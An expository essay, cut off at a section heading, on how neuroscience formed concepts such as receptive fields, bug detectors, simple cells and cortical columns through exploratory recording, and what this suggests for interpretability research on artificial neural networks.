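# What neuroscience's exploratory tradition teaches research on artificial neural networks

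## Recording from neurons and forming concepts from what is found

Neuroscientists learned much of what they know about single brain cells by exploration. They recorded a cell's electrical activity while varying what an animal saw or did, looked for a pattern and named it. Some of these names, such as "receptive field", have been useful for decades, but others stayed in use after evidence had emerged against the concepts they described. Researchers who study artificial neural networks, the programs behind present-day image recognition and chatbots, now work in much the same way. They vary a trained network's input, observe how the numbers inside it change and name what they find.

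Recording activity and forming concepts from it carries two risks, in neuroscience and in research on artificial networks. Researchers may settle on a name before checking that it means much outside the original experiment. Activity in a system may also correlate with some property of the world even though the system doesn't use that property. These risks matter in practice. In 2017, researchers applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor whose wiring they fully knew, and the methods failed to explain how it worked.

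### Spikes, receptive fields and tuning curves

A neuron keeps a small voltage across its outer membrane. Signals from other neurons raise or lower this voltage, and when it passes a threshold, the neuron produces a spike, or action potential. A spike is a pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second and travels along the axon, the cell's output fibre, towards other cells. One neuron's spikes all look much alike, so neuroscientists mostly count them, and they call the number per second the firing rate.

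In single-cell recording, an experimenter counts one cell's spikes with a microelectrode, a very fine metal or glass probe lowered until it picks up that cell more strongly than its neighbours. Suppose the experimenter moves a bright bar around a screen while recording from a cell in a visual area of a cat's brain, and the cell's firing rate changes only when the bar crosses one small patch. That patch is the cell's receptive field, the part of the stimulus space in which a stimulus changes the cell's activity. Haueis (2022) points out in *Exploratory Concept Formation and Tool Development in Neuroscience* that a technique like this includes both the device and instructions for using it to find the stimulus that drives the cell. Those instructions give "receptive field" its meaning in the laboratory.

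Next, the experimenter rotates the bar inside the patch. The invented numbers below are in spikes per second, with three presentations at each angle.

| Bar orientation | First | Second | Third | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (horizontal) | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 30° | 9 | 12 | 9 | 10 |
| 60° | 27 | 33 | 30 | 30 |
| 90° (vertical) | 41 | 45 | 40 | 42 |
| 120° | 24 | 30 | 27 | 27 |
| 150° | 8 | 11 | 8 | 9 |

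Plotting the means against orientation and joining the points gives a tuning curve. The curve rises from 4 spikes per second for a horizontal bar to 42 for a vertical one (90 degrees), then falls to 9 at 150 degrees and returns to 4 at 180 degrees, where the bar is horizontal again. Neuroscientists call 90 degrees the cell's preferred orientation. They also measure the cell's selectivity, for instance by dividing the difference between the strongest and weakest mean by their sum, which here gives (42 − 4)/(42 + 4), or about 0.83. A cell that fired equally at every angle would score 0.

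The experimenter varied only the bar's angle and held its length, brightness and speed fixed. A firing rate of 28 could come from a bar near 60 degrees or one near 120, and perhaps from a dim vertical bar. If the preferred angle shifted with brightness, the cell would have mixed selectivity, meaning that it responds to a combination of variables and no single-variable label fits it. The table would not show this shift, because every bar had the same brightness.

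### The same measurements in an artificial network

An artificial network consists of units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the unit's activation:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant; f often just turns negative sums into zero. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them in small steps, over many examples, until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones.

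Some units are small enough to check by hand. For example, a unit might have nine inputs, the pixels in a three-by-three patch, with 1 for bright and 0 for dark. Its weights are −1, 2, −1 in every row, and b is zero. A bright vertical line down the middle gives 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. A horizontal line through the middle gives −1 + 2 − 1 = 0, and so does either diagonal. An experimenter who showed the unit only these lines would draw a tuning curve with a single peak and call the unit a "vertical-line detector". That label fits the lines tested, but the unit also gives 2 for a lone bright pixel in the centre and 4 for two bright pixels in the middle column. The experimenter could correct the label by looking at the weights, but a neuroscientist seldom has anything like them.

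An activation corresponds to a firing rate, and a weight corresponds to the strength of a connection between two neurons. Activations are usually easier to work with than firing rates because the same input gives the same number each time, so researchers don't need to average repeated measurements. Ablation means removing or silencing a part to see what changes, for example by setting a unit's activation to zero. The equivalent in brains is a lesion or an inactivation. Decoding means training a simple readout, often just a weighted sum, to recover a variable from the activity of many cells or units. In work on artificial networks, the readout is usually called a probe. Researchers fit it on one set of inputs and test it on another.

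Interpretability research tries to explain what the internal parts of a trained network do. Researchers can see every number in the network, but a large network has billions of weights, and a list of them explains very little. Engineers have met this problem with other artefacts too. *Stretching the Traditional Notion of Experiment in Computing* (Schiaffonati, 2015) describes autonomous robots whose designers cannot predict how they will behave among people and unfamiliar obstacles. The designers therefore run experiments to find out what the robots do, without a clear hypothesis to test.

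### Exploratory experiments

In the standard picture of science, an experiment tests a hypothesis derived from a theory. Steinle (1997), in *Entering New Fields*, described another kind, which he called exploratory experimentation. Scientists typically practise it when they have no theory, or even concepts, for what they are seeing. The philosopher Richard Burian used the same term that year for Jean Brachet's work on nucleic acids. Brachet had looked for correlations between when and where nucleic acids were present in cells and the changes that followed.

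Steinle's main case is electromagnetism. In July 1820 Hans Christian Ørsted announced that a wire connected to a battery moves a nearby compass needle. Other researchers easily repeated the effect but could hardly describe it, because it did not seem to fit the familiar concepts of attraction and repulsion. In *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation* (2016), Steinle recounts that a description of the apparatus, which was only a battery, a wire and a needle, often took half a page and still covered just one experiment.

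In the strategy Steinle found in such episodes, the experimenter first varies many conditions systematically to learn which are indispensable to the effect and which only modify it. The experimenter then states stable rules, often in the form "if this, then that", and looks for concepts that express those rules in terms of the indispensable conditions. Old concepts may need to be revised or replaced. *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology* (Elliott, 2007) adds a last element from Steinle's account, an arrangement that contains only the necessary conditions and so shows the rule as plainly as possible.

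Goethe's colour experiments show all of this on a small scale. Ribe and Steinle (2002), in *Exploratory Experimentation*, describe how Goethe looked through a prism at painted images and varied their shape, size, colour and orientation, as well as the prism's angle and distance. He found that a border between light and dark, parallel to the prism's axis, was indispensable for colour; borders at right angles showed none. Contrast was a modifying condition, since stronger contrast made the coloured fringes more intense. His rule was that, with the prism's refracting angle held downward, white below black gives red and yellow, and white above black gives blue and violet. He made the coloured fringe his basic concept and derived the familiar spectrum from it, with green arising where yellow and blue fringes overlap.

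Goethe's rule still holds, but physicists explain the fringes as Newton would have, by saying that a prism bends different colours by different amounts. Goethe had found a correct regularity through careful exploration, but he was wrong about what depends on what, and took Newton's evidence for a special case of his own rule.

*Exploratory Experiments* (Franklin, 2005) argues that exploration is useful not only in a conceptual crisis but also when scientists have "wide" instruments, which measure many features of a system at once. In the 1980s, biologists who wanted to know which yeast genes change their activity as a cell divides could measure only about one gene at a time, and each measurement could take more than a day. They needed a good reason to pick a gene, and two decades of this work identified roughly 100 such genes. In 1998, Paul Spellman and colleagues measured nearly all the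 yeast genes together, in some 400,000 measurements, and found about 800 such genes. They relied on background theory about genes and cell division but had no local theory, meaning a prior account of the particular genes they were measuring. Software that logs every activation in a neural network is also a wide instrument.

Colaço (2018), in *Rethinking the Role of Theory in Exploratory Experimentation*, argues that an experiment is exploratory because of how researchers use a local theory, not because they lack one. They can use a theory without testing it. This seems right for recording experiments. An electrophysiologist relies on a theory of spikes and axons to trust the electrode, but can still have no idea what the cell does. Similarly, someone who shows an image network photographs sorted into dogs, cars and faces is guessing that these categories matter inside the network, and the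 experiment won't test that guess unless it is designed to.

### What a new concept has to achieve

Researchers can easily name what they find through exploration, but it is harder to know which names to keep. Haueis divides concept formation into three steps, which the table illustrates with an invented cell.

1. Researchers give an operational definition, which defines the concept by the experimental conditions under which its effect appears. A "vertical-bar cell" might be a cell that fires most when a bar of a certain length and brightness crosses its receptive field within 15 degrees of vertical.
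2. They compare those conditions with conditions outside the laboratory. Does the cell fire in the same way when the cat walks among trees, with its eyes moving and dozens of edges in view?
3. They use tools to fix, at least tentatively, what the name refers to. If the electrode picked up two neighbouring cells, or nobody can tell which type of cell it was, then it is unclear what "vertical-bar cell" is a name for.

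Haueis adds two norms for judging the outcome. A concept should be anchored, meaning that it picks out an activity, input or output characteristic of the whole mechanism under study. It should also be open-ended, so that other researchers can apply it beyond the setting where it arose and adapt it to different details. His example of a successful concept is the "bug detector" in the frog's optic nerve, which satisfies both norms, while other concepts satisfy only one.

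In *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, a later version of the account, Haueis and Margulies (2026) argue that success depends on what researchers want to know. A property that helps one field describe how the brain uses energy may not help another explain thought. They also warn that a definition tied to a single technique is hard to apply elsewhere.

Premature concept fixation happens when researchers label a finding without establishing what the label refers to, then build on it as if they had. An open-ended label makes this worse because researchers apply it to new cases before anyone knows what it refers to.

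In colour science, for example, classical theory held that the mixture of wavelengths reaching the eye from a point determines the colour seen there. Edwin Land tested this in a long series of experiments that began in the 1950s. In one of them, as Ribe and Steinle relate, he lit collages of coloured paper so that a white patch in one collage and a green patch in another sent exactly the same amounts of long-, middle- and short-wavelength light to the eye. Observers still saw white and green. Land concluded that the classical theory was valid for spots of light in total darkness, the conditions under which it was developed, but had limited relevance to ordinary scenes with many objects.

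Steinle describes "formative periods" in which concepts are flexible, after which scientists stop revising them and simply use them. Research probably couldn't progress if concepts never became fixed, but the concepts formed in these periods can shape a field for decades. Ampère in 1820 and Faraday in 1821 started from the same effect but arrived at incompatible concepts. Ampère's was forces acting at a distance, and Faraday's was lines of force. Physicists were still arguing over the two frameworks in the second half of the century.

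Haueis and Margulies argue that, early in an investigation, an ambiguous term can be better than the sharply defined one usually recommended, because it encourages researchers to pursue several hypotheses "rather than prematurely closing off alternatives". They accept that the concept must eventually be tied to something specific. The risk is that researchers become comfortable with the vague term and never look for what that is.

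### Activity that tracks a variable the system does not use

The second worry is that a unit with an accurate label may have no effect on the network's output. If the nine-pixel unit is put back into a network but every weight leading out of it is zero, its tuning curve stays the same. A probe that reads its activation can still tell the vertical line from the horizontal one without error, since the vertical line gives 6 and the horizontal line gives 0. Yet the network's output would be the same without the unit, because its activation is always multiplied by zero. Ablating the unit would reveal this lack of effect, which can't be detected by recording from the unit alone.

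In practice, the system more often uses something that only correlates with the named variable. If most of the dogs in a set of photographs stand on grass, a unit that responds to green will look like a dog unit. Probes need particular care, because training a probe selects whatever combination of activations best predicts the variable, and later layers may never use that combination.

Brain imaging faces the same limit. Haueis (2014), in *Meeting the brain on its own terms*, argues that correlational techniques cannot by themselves establish causes. He takes a stricter standard from the philosopher Carl Craver, under which a part belongs to a mechanism only if manipulating the whole system changes the part's activity and manipulating the part changes what the whole system does. A tuning curve can provide evidence only for the first condition, and testing the second requires interfering with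 the part.

Interfering with part of a system can also mislead researchers about what that part does. Removing a computer's power supply stops every program, but the power supply doesn't perform any of their computations. If two units in a network carry the same information, removing either one may change nothing, even though the network uses both.

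## Receptive fields and feature detectors in the visual system

The term "receptive field" comes from the study of reflexes. In 1906 the physiologist Charles Sherrington used it for the area of a dog's skin where a touch could set off a particular reflex, such as scratching. In 1938 Keffer Hartline applied it to the eye. He recorded from single fibres of the frog's optic nerve, which are the axons of ganglion cells, the retina's output cells. He defined a ganglion cell's receptive field as the region of the retina where a change in brightness made that cell fire. Unlike Sherrington's usage, this definition did not require any effect on the animal's behaviour.

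*What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) summarises what Hartline found using a small spot of light. ON cells fired when the spot appeared, OFF cells fired when it disappeared, and ON-OFF cells fired briefly at both moments.

In 1953 Stephen Kuffler found that in cats the centre of a receptive field and the ring around it, the surround, have opposite effects. If light on the centre makes a cell fire, light on the surround reduces the firing, so a large spot can have less effect than a small one. Horace Barlow found the same opposition in the frog's ON-OFF cells that year, but in its OFF cells the effects of centre and periphery added up. Hartline had not counted the surround as part of the field, because light there does not make the cell fire by itself. Kuffler did count it, and Lettvin and colleagues followed him, "with apologies to Dr. Hartline".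 Barlow, Kuffler and Richard FitzHugh later found that a cat's receptive fields change size with the general level of light, so a map of a field describes a cell under particular conditions.

Barlow also proposed that ON-OFF cells act as fly detectors, noting that a fly about five centimetres away would roughly fill the field of one of these cells. Six years later Lettvin and colleagues gave almost the same name to a different group of cells.

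### The frog's four kinds of fibre

Lettvin and colleagues suspected that spots of light were the wrong stimulus. A frog's retina has about a million light receptors and half a million ganglion cells, and each ganglion cell receives signals from many thousands of receptors. If ganglion cells signaled only where light had increased or decreased, the brain would get a few blurred pictures, and it would be hard to explain why the receptors are so finely spaced. A spot also has an edge, a size, a curvature and a contrast with its background. Laws found using only spots may be true "and yet, in a sense, be misleading".

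They compared the problem to decoding the reports of a man who watches clouds for a weather station. Someone who can see the same sky can work out his code, but flashing lights at him won't reveal it, because he has no words for flashes.

So they planned to show the frog as many kinds of things as they could, including things it would eat or flee from. They placed the frog facing the inside of an aluminium hemisphere and moved objects over its inner surface with a magnet held behind it. They recorded from single optic nerve fibres and from their endings in the brain, and found four main groups of fibres, which they named after what made them fire. Widths are in degrees of visual angle.

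| Fibre group | Typical field width | Fires for | Does not fire for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained contrast detectors | 2° | A sharp edge that moves into the field, even after it stops | A change in general lighting |
| Net convexity detectors | 7° | A small dark object, or the corner of a large one | A straight edge |
| Moving-edge detectors | 12° | Any visible edge in motion | An edge that stays still |
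| Net dimming detectors | 15° | A drop in light, or a large dark object | A rise in light |

Two of Hartline's classes were kept under new names. His ON-OFF fibres were the moving-edge detectors, and his OFF fibres were the dimming detectors. A contrast detector did not respond when the general lighting came on, but if a sharp edge was already in its field, turning on the light produced exactly the response that Hartline had reported for ON fibres. A spot of light has an edge, so Hartline's ON cells may have been responding to the edges of his spots, which he could not have discovered by using more spots.

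The convexity detectors were new. In a typical test, the experimenters moved a dark square eight degrees wide through a seven-degree field. The fibre was silent when a side led and fired well when a corner did. It responded little or not at all to a pattern of dots moving as a whole, but it did respond when one dot moved relative to the others. Another test used a large colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's point of view. Waving the photograph produced no response, but moving a fly-sized object across it produced an excellent one. When the experimenters fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together, there was again no response.

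"What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain" says that this evidence made it tempting to call these fibres "bug perceivers". Later writers called them bug detectors. According to Haueis, the photograph test connects the laboratory definition, "convexity detector", to the frog's life outside the laboratory.

The name "convexity detector" summarises which stimuli made the fibres respond, while "bug detector" also implies something about what the frog uses the signal for. The evidence for that use is indirect. A frog will leap at a dangled piece of meat or any other small moving object, which fits the idea that these fibres guide feeding. But Lettvin and colleagues did not silence the fibres to see whether the frog stopped catching prey. When they recorded from cells deeper in the brain region where the fibres end, none responded like the fibres, and the cells' receptive fields were more than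 30 degrees wide. How the brain uses the convexity signal was still unknown.

They named each fibre after the quality that excites it most, and treated its response as a measure of how much of that quality a stimulus has. They preferred this to measuring tuning curves because a shape has too many independent properties to vary one at a time. They reckoned that even measuring the effect of curvature alone would require testing all arrangements of three moving spots. Their rule is practical, but it depends on the most effective stimulus being among those tested, and the resulting name gives little information about a fibre's weaker responses. For instance, they found that some convexity detectors responded well to edges that were only slightly curved, and reported these fibres as transitional cases between two of their groups.

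### Oriented edges in the cat's cortex

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found the right stimulus for cells in the visual cortex by accident. *The life of the cortical column* (Haueis, 2016) recounts that they began with Kuffler's light and dark spots, which had worked well in the retina, but the cells in the cat's cortex did not respond. In 1958, after hours of recording from one cell, they slid a glass slide with a black dot on it into their instrument and heard the cell over a loudspeaker as it "went off like a machine gun". The cell was responding to the thin moving shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the cat's eye, not to the dot, and it fired only when the shadow lay within a narrow range of angles.

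Hubel and Wiesel then used bars and edges to sort cells into two classes. A simple cell has a long, narrow field with separate regions where a spot of light raises or lowers its firing, so a bar at the right angle and in the right place drives it best. A complex cell, such as the one that fired like a machine gun, also requires a particular angle, but it has no such separate regions and responds to a bar anywhere in its field.

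Hubel and Wiesel also proposed how the cortex could build these responses. Several cells with round fields in the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), the relay between the eye and the cortex, might connect to one simple cell. If the round fields lay in a row, the simple cell would respond to a line along that row. Several simple cells with the same preferred angle but different positions could then feed a complex cell. They inferred this wiring from the cells' responses and had not traced the connections. They also found that cells along a path straight down through the cortex tend to share a preferred angle, which became central to the idea of the cortical column.

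After this discovery, bars and striped patterns called gratings became the standard stimuli for the cortex. Hubel and Wiesel worked in the primary visual cortex, or V1. In his lecture slides *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, Olshausen asks whether simple and complex cells are real categories or a result of testing neurons with bars of light.

In a 1991 review, Bernt Skottun and colleagues measured how strongly a cell's firing rises and falls as the stripes of a grating drift past. Nearly all the cells above 1.0 on their scale were simple by the usual tests, and those below 1.0 were complex. That agreement supports the distinction between the two classes, although they accepted that some cells do not clearly belong to either. According to *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images in primary visual cortex*, many V1 neurons are neither simple nor complex.

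Experimenters have to choose which stimuli to show a cell. Olshausen considers a patch of only eight by eight pixels, each with 64 possible shades of grey. There are 64⁶⁴ different patches of this kind, which is more than 10¹⁰⁰. Experimenters can show a cell only a tiny fraction of them, so their ideas about what the cell might respond to determine what they can find.

### Barlow's doctrine and Marr's complaint

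In 1972 Barlow turned the idea of the feature detector into a general theory that he called a neuron doctrine for perceptual psychology. He proposed that the sensory system represents the world as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. In his theory, perception corresponds to the activity of a small number of high-level neurons in a very large population. Each of these neurons stands for a pattern of events about as complex as the events a word stands for, and a higher firing rate signals greater certainty that the pattern is present.

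If the doctrine were right, identifying what single neurons detect would explain much of perception. But the doctrine is hard to apply to an ordinary V1 cell. If a cell tuned to vertical bars fires more slowly, Barlow would take this to mean that a vertical bar is less certain. Yet, as in the earlier tuning-curve example, the bar may only be tilted or dim, with no uncertainty about what is on the screen. Another part of the brain would need the activity of other cells to tell these cases apart. Barlow was writing about high-level neurons, which might be more specific, but experimenters had tested few of those with a wide range of stimuli.

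In *Vision* (1982), the vision theorist David Marr objected that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons was like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers. He argued that finding a "grandmother cell", which fires only when a person sees their grandmother, would show that such a cell exists, but not why the brain has one or how it builds the cell's response from the outputs of earlier cells.

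Marr held that a full explanation has three levels: what a system computes and why, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry it out. A cash register, for example, computes sums, and addition is the right operation because of how prices combine. The register might add in decimal or binary, with gears or transistors. Someone who recorded from one gear could draw an accurate tuning curve for it and still not know that the machine adds.

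Marr's complaint is fair when applied to the label "bug detector", which gives a purpose but no procedure. It is less fair to the researchers, because Hubel and Wiesel had proposed a procedure, and Lettvin and colleagues had planned to look for one in the bipolar cells, which lie between the receptors and the ganglion cells. Lettvin's group expected to find simpler operations there that combine into the four they had named. Both groups described the cells' responses first, which gave them something to explain.

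### How well receptive fields predict responses

Carandini, Demb and colleagues (2005), in *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?*, proposed a demanding test for the concept of the receptive field. They argued that neuroscientists can say they know what the visual system does when they can predict its response to any stimulus, including natural scenes.

To predict a neuron's firing rate, researchers need a more exact definition of the receptive field. Until the 1990s, the standard definition was a set of weights, one for each point in the image. Researchers use these weights to calculate the predicted rate in much the same way as an artificial unit's activation, with brightness values as the inputs. The formula is a hypothesis about the neuron, but it is exactly true of an artificial unit that takes pixels as its inputs, because engineers built the unit that way.

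Experimenters can estimate the weights by showing a cell random visual noise and averaging the images that came just before its spikes. Points that tend to be bright before a spike get positive weights, and dark points get negative ones. This method can work very well in the retina. For one ganglion cell in a guinea pig, a model of this kind explained 81% of the variance in firing when the experimenters played new flickering light with the same average brightness and contrast as the flicker they had used to build the model. Carandini and colleagues warn that the predictions would quickly get worse if almost any aspect of the test stimulus changed. Higher contrast, for instance, makes the cell less sensitive and speeds up its response.

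In V1 the predictions are weaker. Some of the variation in a cell's firing is noise, which no model could predict, so researchers often report how much of the remaining, explainable variance a model predicts. Stephen David and Jack Gallant (2005) found that a model of V1 neurons predicted about 40% of the explainable variance when monkeys saw stimuli that simulated free viewing of a natural scene. For V4, a later visual area, unpublished work by Gallant put the figure at about 10%.

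Olshausen's slides show similar results for anaesthetised cats. He and his colleagues mapped receptive fields with artificial patterns, then used the maps to predict responses to films, including *The Big Lebowski*. The correlation between predicted and actual firing was well below 0.5 for most cells, close to zero for some and nearly 0.8 for one. A correlation of 0.5 means that the predictions explain a quarter of the variance.

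The choice of stimulus explains part of this failure. David and colleagues (2004) estimated each V1 neuron's field separately from gratings and from natural images. A field estimated from one kind of stimulus predicted responses to that kind better than to the other. The range of angles and stripe widths that excited a cell was fairly stable across the two, but the pattern of what suppressed it changed in complex ways. The orientation preferences that earlier experimenters named these cells after therefore carry over to natural images, and most of what those experimenters missed concerned how the cells are suppressed and how their responses develop over time. *Broadband visual stimuli improve neuronal representation and sensory perception* adds that single V1 neurons can be highly specific to particular natural images, in ways that their responses to gratings don't predict.

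Another part of the explanation lies outside the classical receptive field, the region where a stimulus can make the cell fire by itself. James Knierim and David Van Essen (1992) showed V1 cells a short line inside the field, with or without a texture of similar lines around it. Across 122 cells, the texture reduced the response by 34% on average. For 41% of the cells, the reduction depended on the angle of the surrounding lines, and most of these cells fired more when the central line differed in angle from the lines around it. A tuning curve measured with a single bar on a blank screen misses these effects. Hartline had faced the question of whether the ring around a ganglion cell's field was part of the field, and Kuffler had included it. Extending the field in this way is less attractive in V1, where the surround changes what a cell responds to as well as how strongly it responds.

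### The other 85 per cent

Bruno Olshausen and David Field estimated in *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* (2005) that neuroscientists had yet to account for as much as 85% of V1's function. Olshausen's slides show the calculation, which multiplies two estimates.

Olshausen and Field began by estimating the share of V1 neurons that experimenters had properly studied. Microelectrodes tend to pick up cells with large spikes and high firing rates, and experimenters pass over cells that do not respond to their stimuli. The brain's energy supply suggests that neurons in primate cortex average roughly one spike per second or less, but many published recordings have much higher background rates. According to the slides, 50 to 60% of neurons are missed because of low firing rates, another 5 to 10% because of small spikes, and 5 to 10% because they seem unresponsive. Allowing for overlap, Olshausen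 and Field took 40% as a generous figure for the share studied.

They estimated that standard models explained 30 to 40% of the variance in those neurons' responses to natural scenes. Since those neurons make up an estimated 40% of the population, the models account for 12 to 16% of the whole population's responses, which leaves roughly 85% unexplained.

They gave five reasons for the gap. First, the sampling of neurons is biased. Second, the stimuli, such as spots, bars and gratings, are biased. Third, the theories are biased, because scientists prefer to publish cases in which a theory explains the data. Fourth, V1 neurons depend heavily on one another. The LGN supplies less than 5% of the excitatory input to the cortical layer that receives its signals, and in one experiment the ongoing activity of the surrounding population could account for 80% of the variance in a single neuron's responses.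 Fifth, natural scenes produce responses that standard models do not predict.

The 85% is a rough estimate. The calculation counts all unrecorded neurons as unexplained, although some of them probably behave like those already studied. It also uses variance explained as a measure of understanding. A model with millions of fitted weights could predict every spike and still fail Marr's test, and a simple theory could be right about a cell's main function but miss most of the variance. The figure is better evidence of how few cells and stimuli the standard account of V1 was based on.

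### What has held up

The basic finding about orientation has held up in much less selective experiments. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* used a microscope instead of an electrode to record 29,608 V1 neurons in mice that were shown tens of thousands of natural images. The analysis kept the 14,504 neurons that responded reliably to repeated images. Their receptive fields resembled Gabor functions, which are patches of parallel light and dark stripes that fade towards the edges. Orientation tuning was therefore evidently not an artifact of testing neurons with bars of light. But the analysis left out the other half of the neurons, so it provides little evidence about the cells that worried Olshausen and Field.

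Orientation tuning is also related to what animals report seeing. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) describes an experiment by Hendrikje Nienborg and Bruce Cumming in which monkeys indicated the orientation of a pattern by moving their eyes. The firing of single V1 neurons predicted the monkeys' answers better than chance, even on trials when the pattern had no orientation. The paper takes this to suggest that random variations in V1 caused the percept. That would mean the brain uses the signal, which a tuning curve alone doesn't show. However, the evidence is a correlation. Later brain areas send signals back to V1, so a decision already forming elsewhere could have changed the V1 neuron's firing.

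Theorists have also offered an answer to Marr's question of why V1 has such cells. In 1996 Olshausen and Field looked for an efficient way to describe natural images, as *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* explains. They treated each image as a sum of basic patterns:

I(x, y) = w₁(x, y)h₁ + w₂(x, y)h₂ + … + w_B(x, y)h_B

Here I(x, y) is the brightness at one point, each w is a pattern, and each h is the amount of that pattern in the image. In a method called sparse coding, a computer program adjusted the patterns to fit many natural images while keeping most of the h's close to zero for any one image. The program had no data from neurons and no instruction to look for edges, but the resulting patterns resembled the receptive fields of simple cells.

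This result gives orientation tuning a purpose, since oriented patterns describe natural scenes efficiently. It also makes the receptive field harder to interpret. In the standard account, a simple cell is a filter that measures how well the image matches its weights. In sparse coding, the cell's activity is one of the h's, the amount of a pattern needed to reconstruct the image, which depends on what the other cells have already accounted for. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) therefore describes the measured field as a "shadow" of the neuron's real role. Both accounts predict similar maps, so an experimenter cannot tell them apart from the map alone and would need to test how cells affect one another, for example when two overlapping patterns could each explain the same edge.

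### Describing neurons in words

*Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) is a large-scale test of the old practice of naming cells. The study used AI models to write and check a description of each of 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4, all recorded in macaque monkeys. It tested the descriptions on "digital twins", artificial networks trained to predict how each recorded neuron responds to an image. It kept only the neurons that the twins predicted reasonably well, which were 84% of those recorded in V1 and 52% in V4.

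For each neuron, the procedure ran as follows.

1. The twin predicted the neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. The researchers took the 15 with the highest predicted responses. If the neuron was active enough at rest for suppression to be visible, they also took the 15 with the lowest.
2. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro model wrote a detailed caption for each photograph. It then read the captions, without the pictures, and wrote a short description of what excited or suppressed the neuron.
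3. Gemini turned the description into prompts for new pictures, and an image generator, Imagen 4.0, produced them.
4. A search program shifted, scaled and rotated each picture to get the strongest or weakest response from the twin.

The researchers then asked whether the best picture for each neuron reached the extremes of the twin's responses to natural photographs. For comparison, they ran the same search on random photographs.

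| Test | Neurons tested | Passed with pictures made from descriptions | Passed with random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, above the 95th percentile | 205 | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, below the 5th percentile | 166 | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, above the 95th percentile | 438 | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, below the 5th percentile | 343 | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The V4 descriptions were about combinations of shape, colour and texture, while those for V1 were mostly about oriented edges, stripe spacing, and whether a feature was light or dark. Lad and colleagues consider the V1 result a check on the method, because the method recovered what neuroscientists already knew about V1 without built-in knowledge of the subject. Hubel and Wiesel found orientation tuning by accident, so it's impressive that an automatic procedure found it from ordinary photographs.

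Nobody told the system that V1 neurons are tuned to orientation, but its instructions did steer it towards writing about orientation. Its captions had to give the "precise orientation" of objects, and its descriptions had to cover how the important features were oriented. Gemini's training text very probably included accounts of V1 as well.

The percentages are also weak evidence that a description gave the correct orientation. Lad and colleagues report that the descriptions often failed to specify orientation, which is one reason they added the search. If a description is only "a sharp edge", the picture may still drive the neuron well because the search program can rotate it. Random photographs are a fairly easy comparison here. Pictures made from other V1 neurons' descriptions would be a harder one, since many would also contain a sharp edge.

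They also measured how similar the neurons were to one another, first using the twins' responses to the top photographs and then using their responses to the pictures made from the descriptions. The two sets of similarities had a correlation of 0.49 in V4 but only 0.25 in V1. The descriptions apparently preserved less of what distinguishes one V1 neuron from another, even though almost all the V1 neurons passed the test for excitation.

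All these results come from the twins. Lad and colleagues did not show the new pictures to monkeys, and they call doing so an essential next step. They also point out that the photographs came from ImageNet, which overlaps heavily with the training data of Gemini, Imagen and the network behind the V4 twins. All these models will easily handle features that are common in ImageNet, so their outputs may match one another better than they match the neuron's responses. Shared bias can't explain the whole result, because the random photographs went through the same twins and mostly failed. But the results don't show whether the descriptions would hold for line drawings, microscope images or random noise.

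Human vocabulary also limits this method. Barlow thought that a high-level neuron might stand for something about as complex as a word does, but a neuron tuned to a feature without a name will get only the nearest available phrase. This may partly explain why 43% of the V1 neurons tested for suppression had no effective description, although Lad and colleagues say that the image generator, or the variety of things that can suppress a neuron, could also be responsible.

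The method also follows Lettvin's rule of naming a cell after what excites it most. It describes a neuron using only the fifteen photographs, out of 1.2 million, that excite it most. A neuron with mixed selectivity could respond moderately to many other things, which the description would leave out.

Lad and colleagues tried to keep the descriptions close to the evidence. Their instructions told Gemini to write "a glossy, dark spherical form with a bright specular highlight" rather than "an eye". Lettvin and colleagues faced the same choice between "convexity detector" and "bug perceiver". The sphere description and "an eye" could fit a neuron's top 15 photographs equally well. To choose between them, an experimenter would have to show the neuron eyes without the highlight, and glossy beads.

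## The cortical column and the default mode network

Neuroscientists have named large brain structures, as well as single cells such as the "convexity detector" and the "simple cell", after patterns in their recordings. Many researchers treated the cortical column as the building block of the cortex long after evidence had built up against that idea. Neuroscientists named the default mode network after a property that every part of the brain shares, and it still became the subject of a large field of research.

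### Mountcastle's recordings

The cerebral cortex is a folded sheet a few millimetres thick. In the 1950s most anatomists thought of it as a stack of horizontal layers. Vernon Mountcastle pushed a microelectrode down through the part of a cat's cortex that receives signals from the skin and body, testing one cell after another. Haueis explains in his history of the column that the cat's heartbeat and breathing kept moving the brain against the electrode. A liquid-filled chamber over the exposed cortex solved this problem and let Mountcastle's group record from single cells for hours.

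In his 1957 paper, Mountcastle sorted the cells by whether they fired when he bent hairs, pressed the skin, rotated a joint or stimulated deeper tissue. When the electrode went straight down, the cells along its path usually responded to the same kind of stimulation, on nearly the same patch of the body. When it went in at 45 degrees, the patch shifted gradually. Mountcastle concluded that the cells form vertical columns, each devoted to one kind of stimulation and at most half a millimetre wide.

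His evidence came from the cells' responses, with little anatomy to support it. He could not find the electrode's track in most of the brains, and his co-workers were doubtful enough to ask him to leave their names off the paper. He and the anatomist Tom Powell then repeated the work in monkeys and took care to trace the electrodes. The kind of stimulation the cells responded to changed about every half millimetre, but the stained tissue had no visible border at those places.

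Mountcastle also acknowledged that the kinds of touch are less neatly separated in an awake animal than they were in his experiments. He did not mention columns when he discussed how a cat tells two nearby touches apart. He had an operational definition of a column, but not yet a reason to think that columns had a function in the cat.

### From a pattern to a theory of the whole cortex

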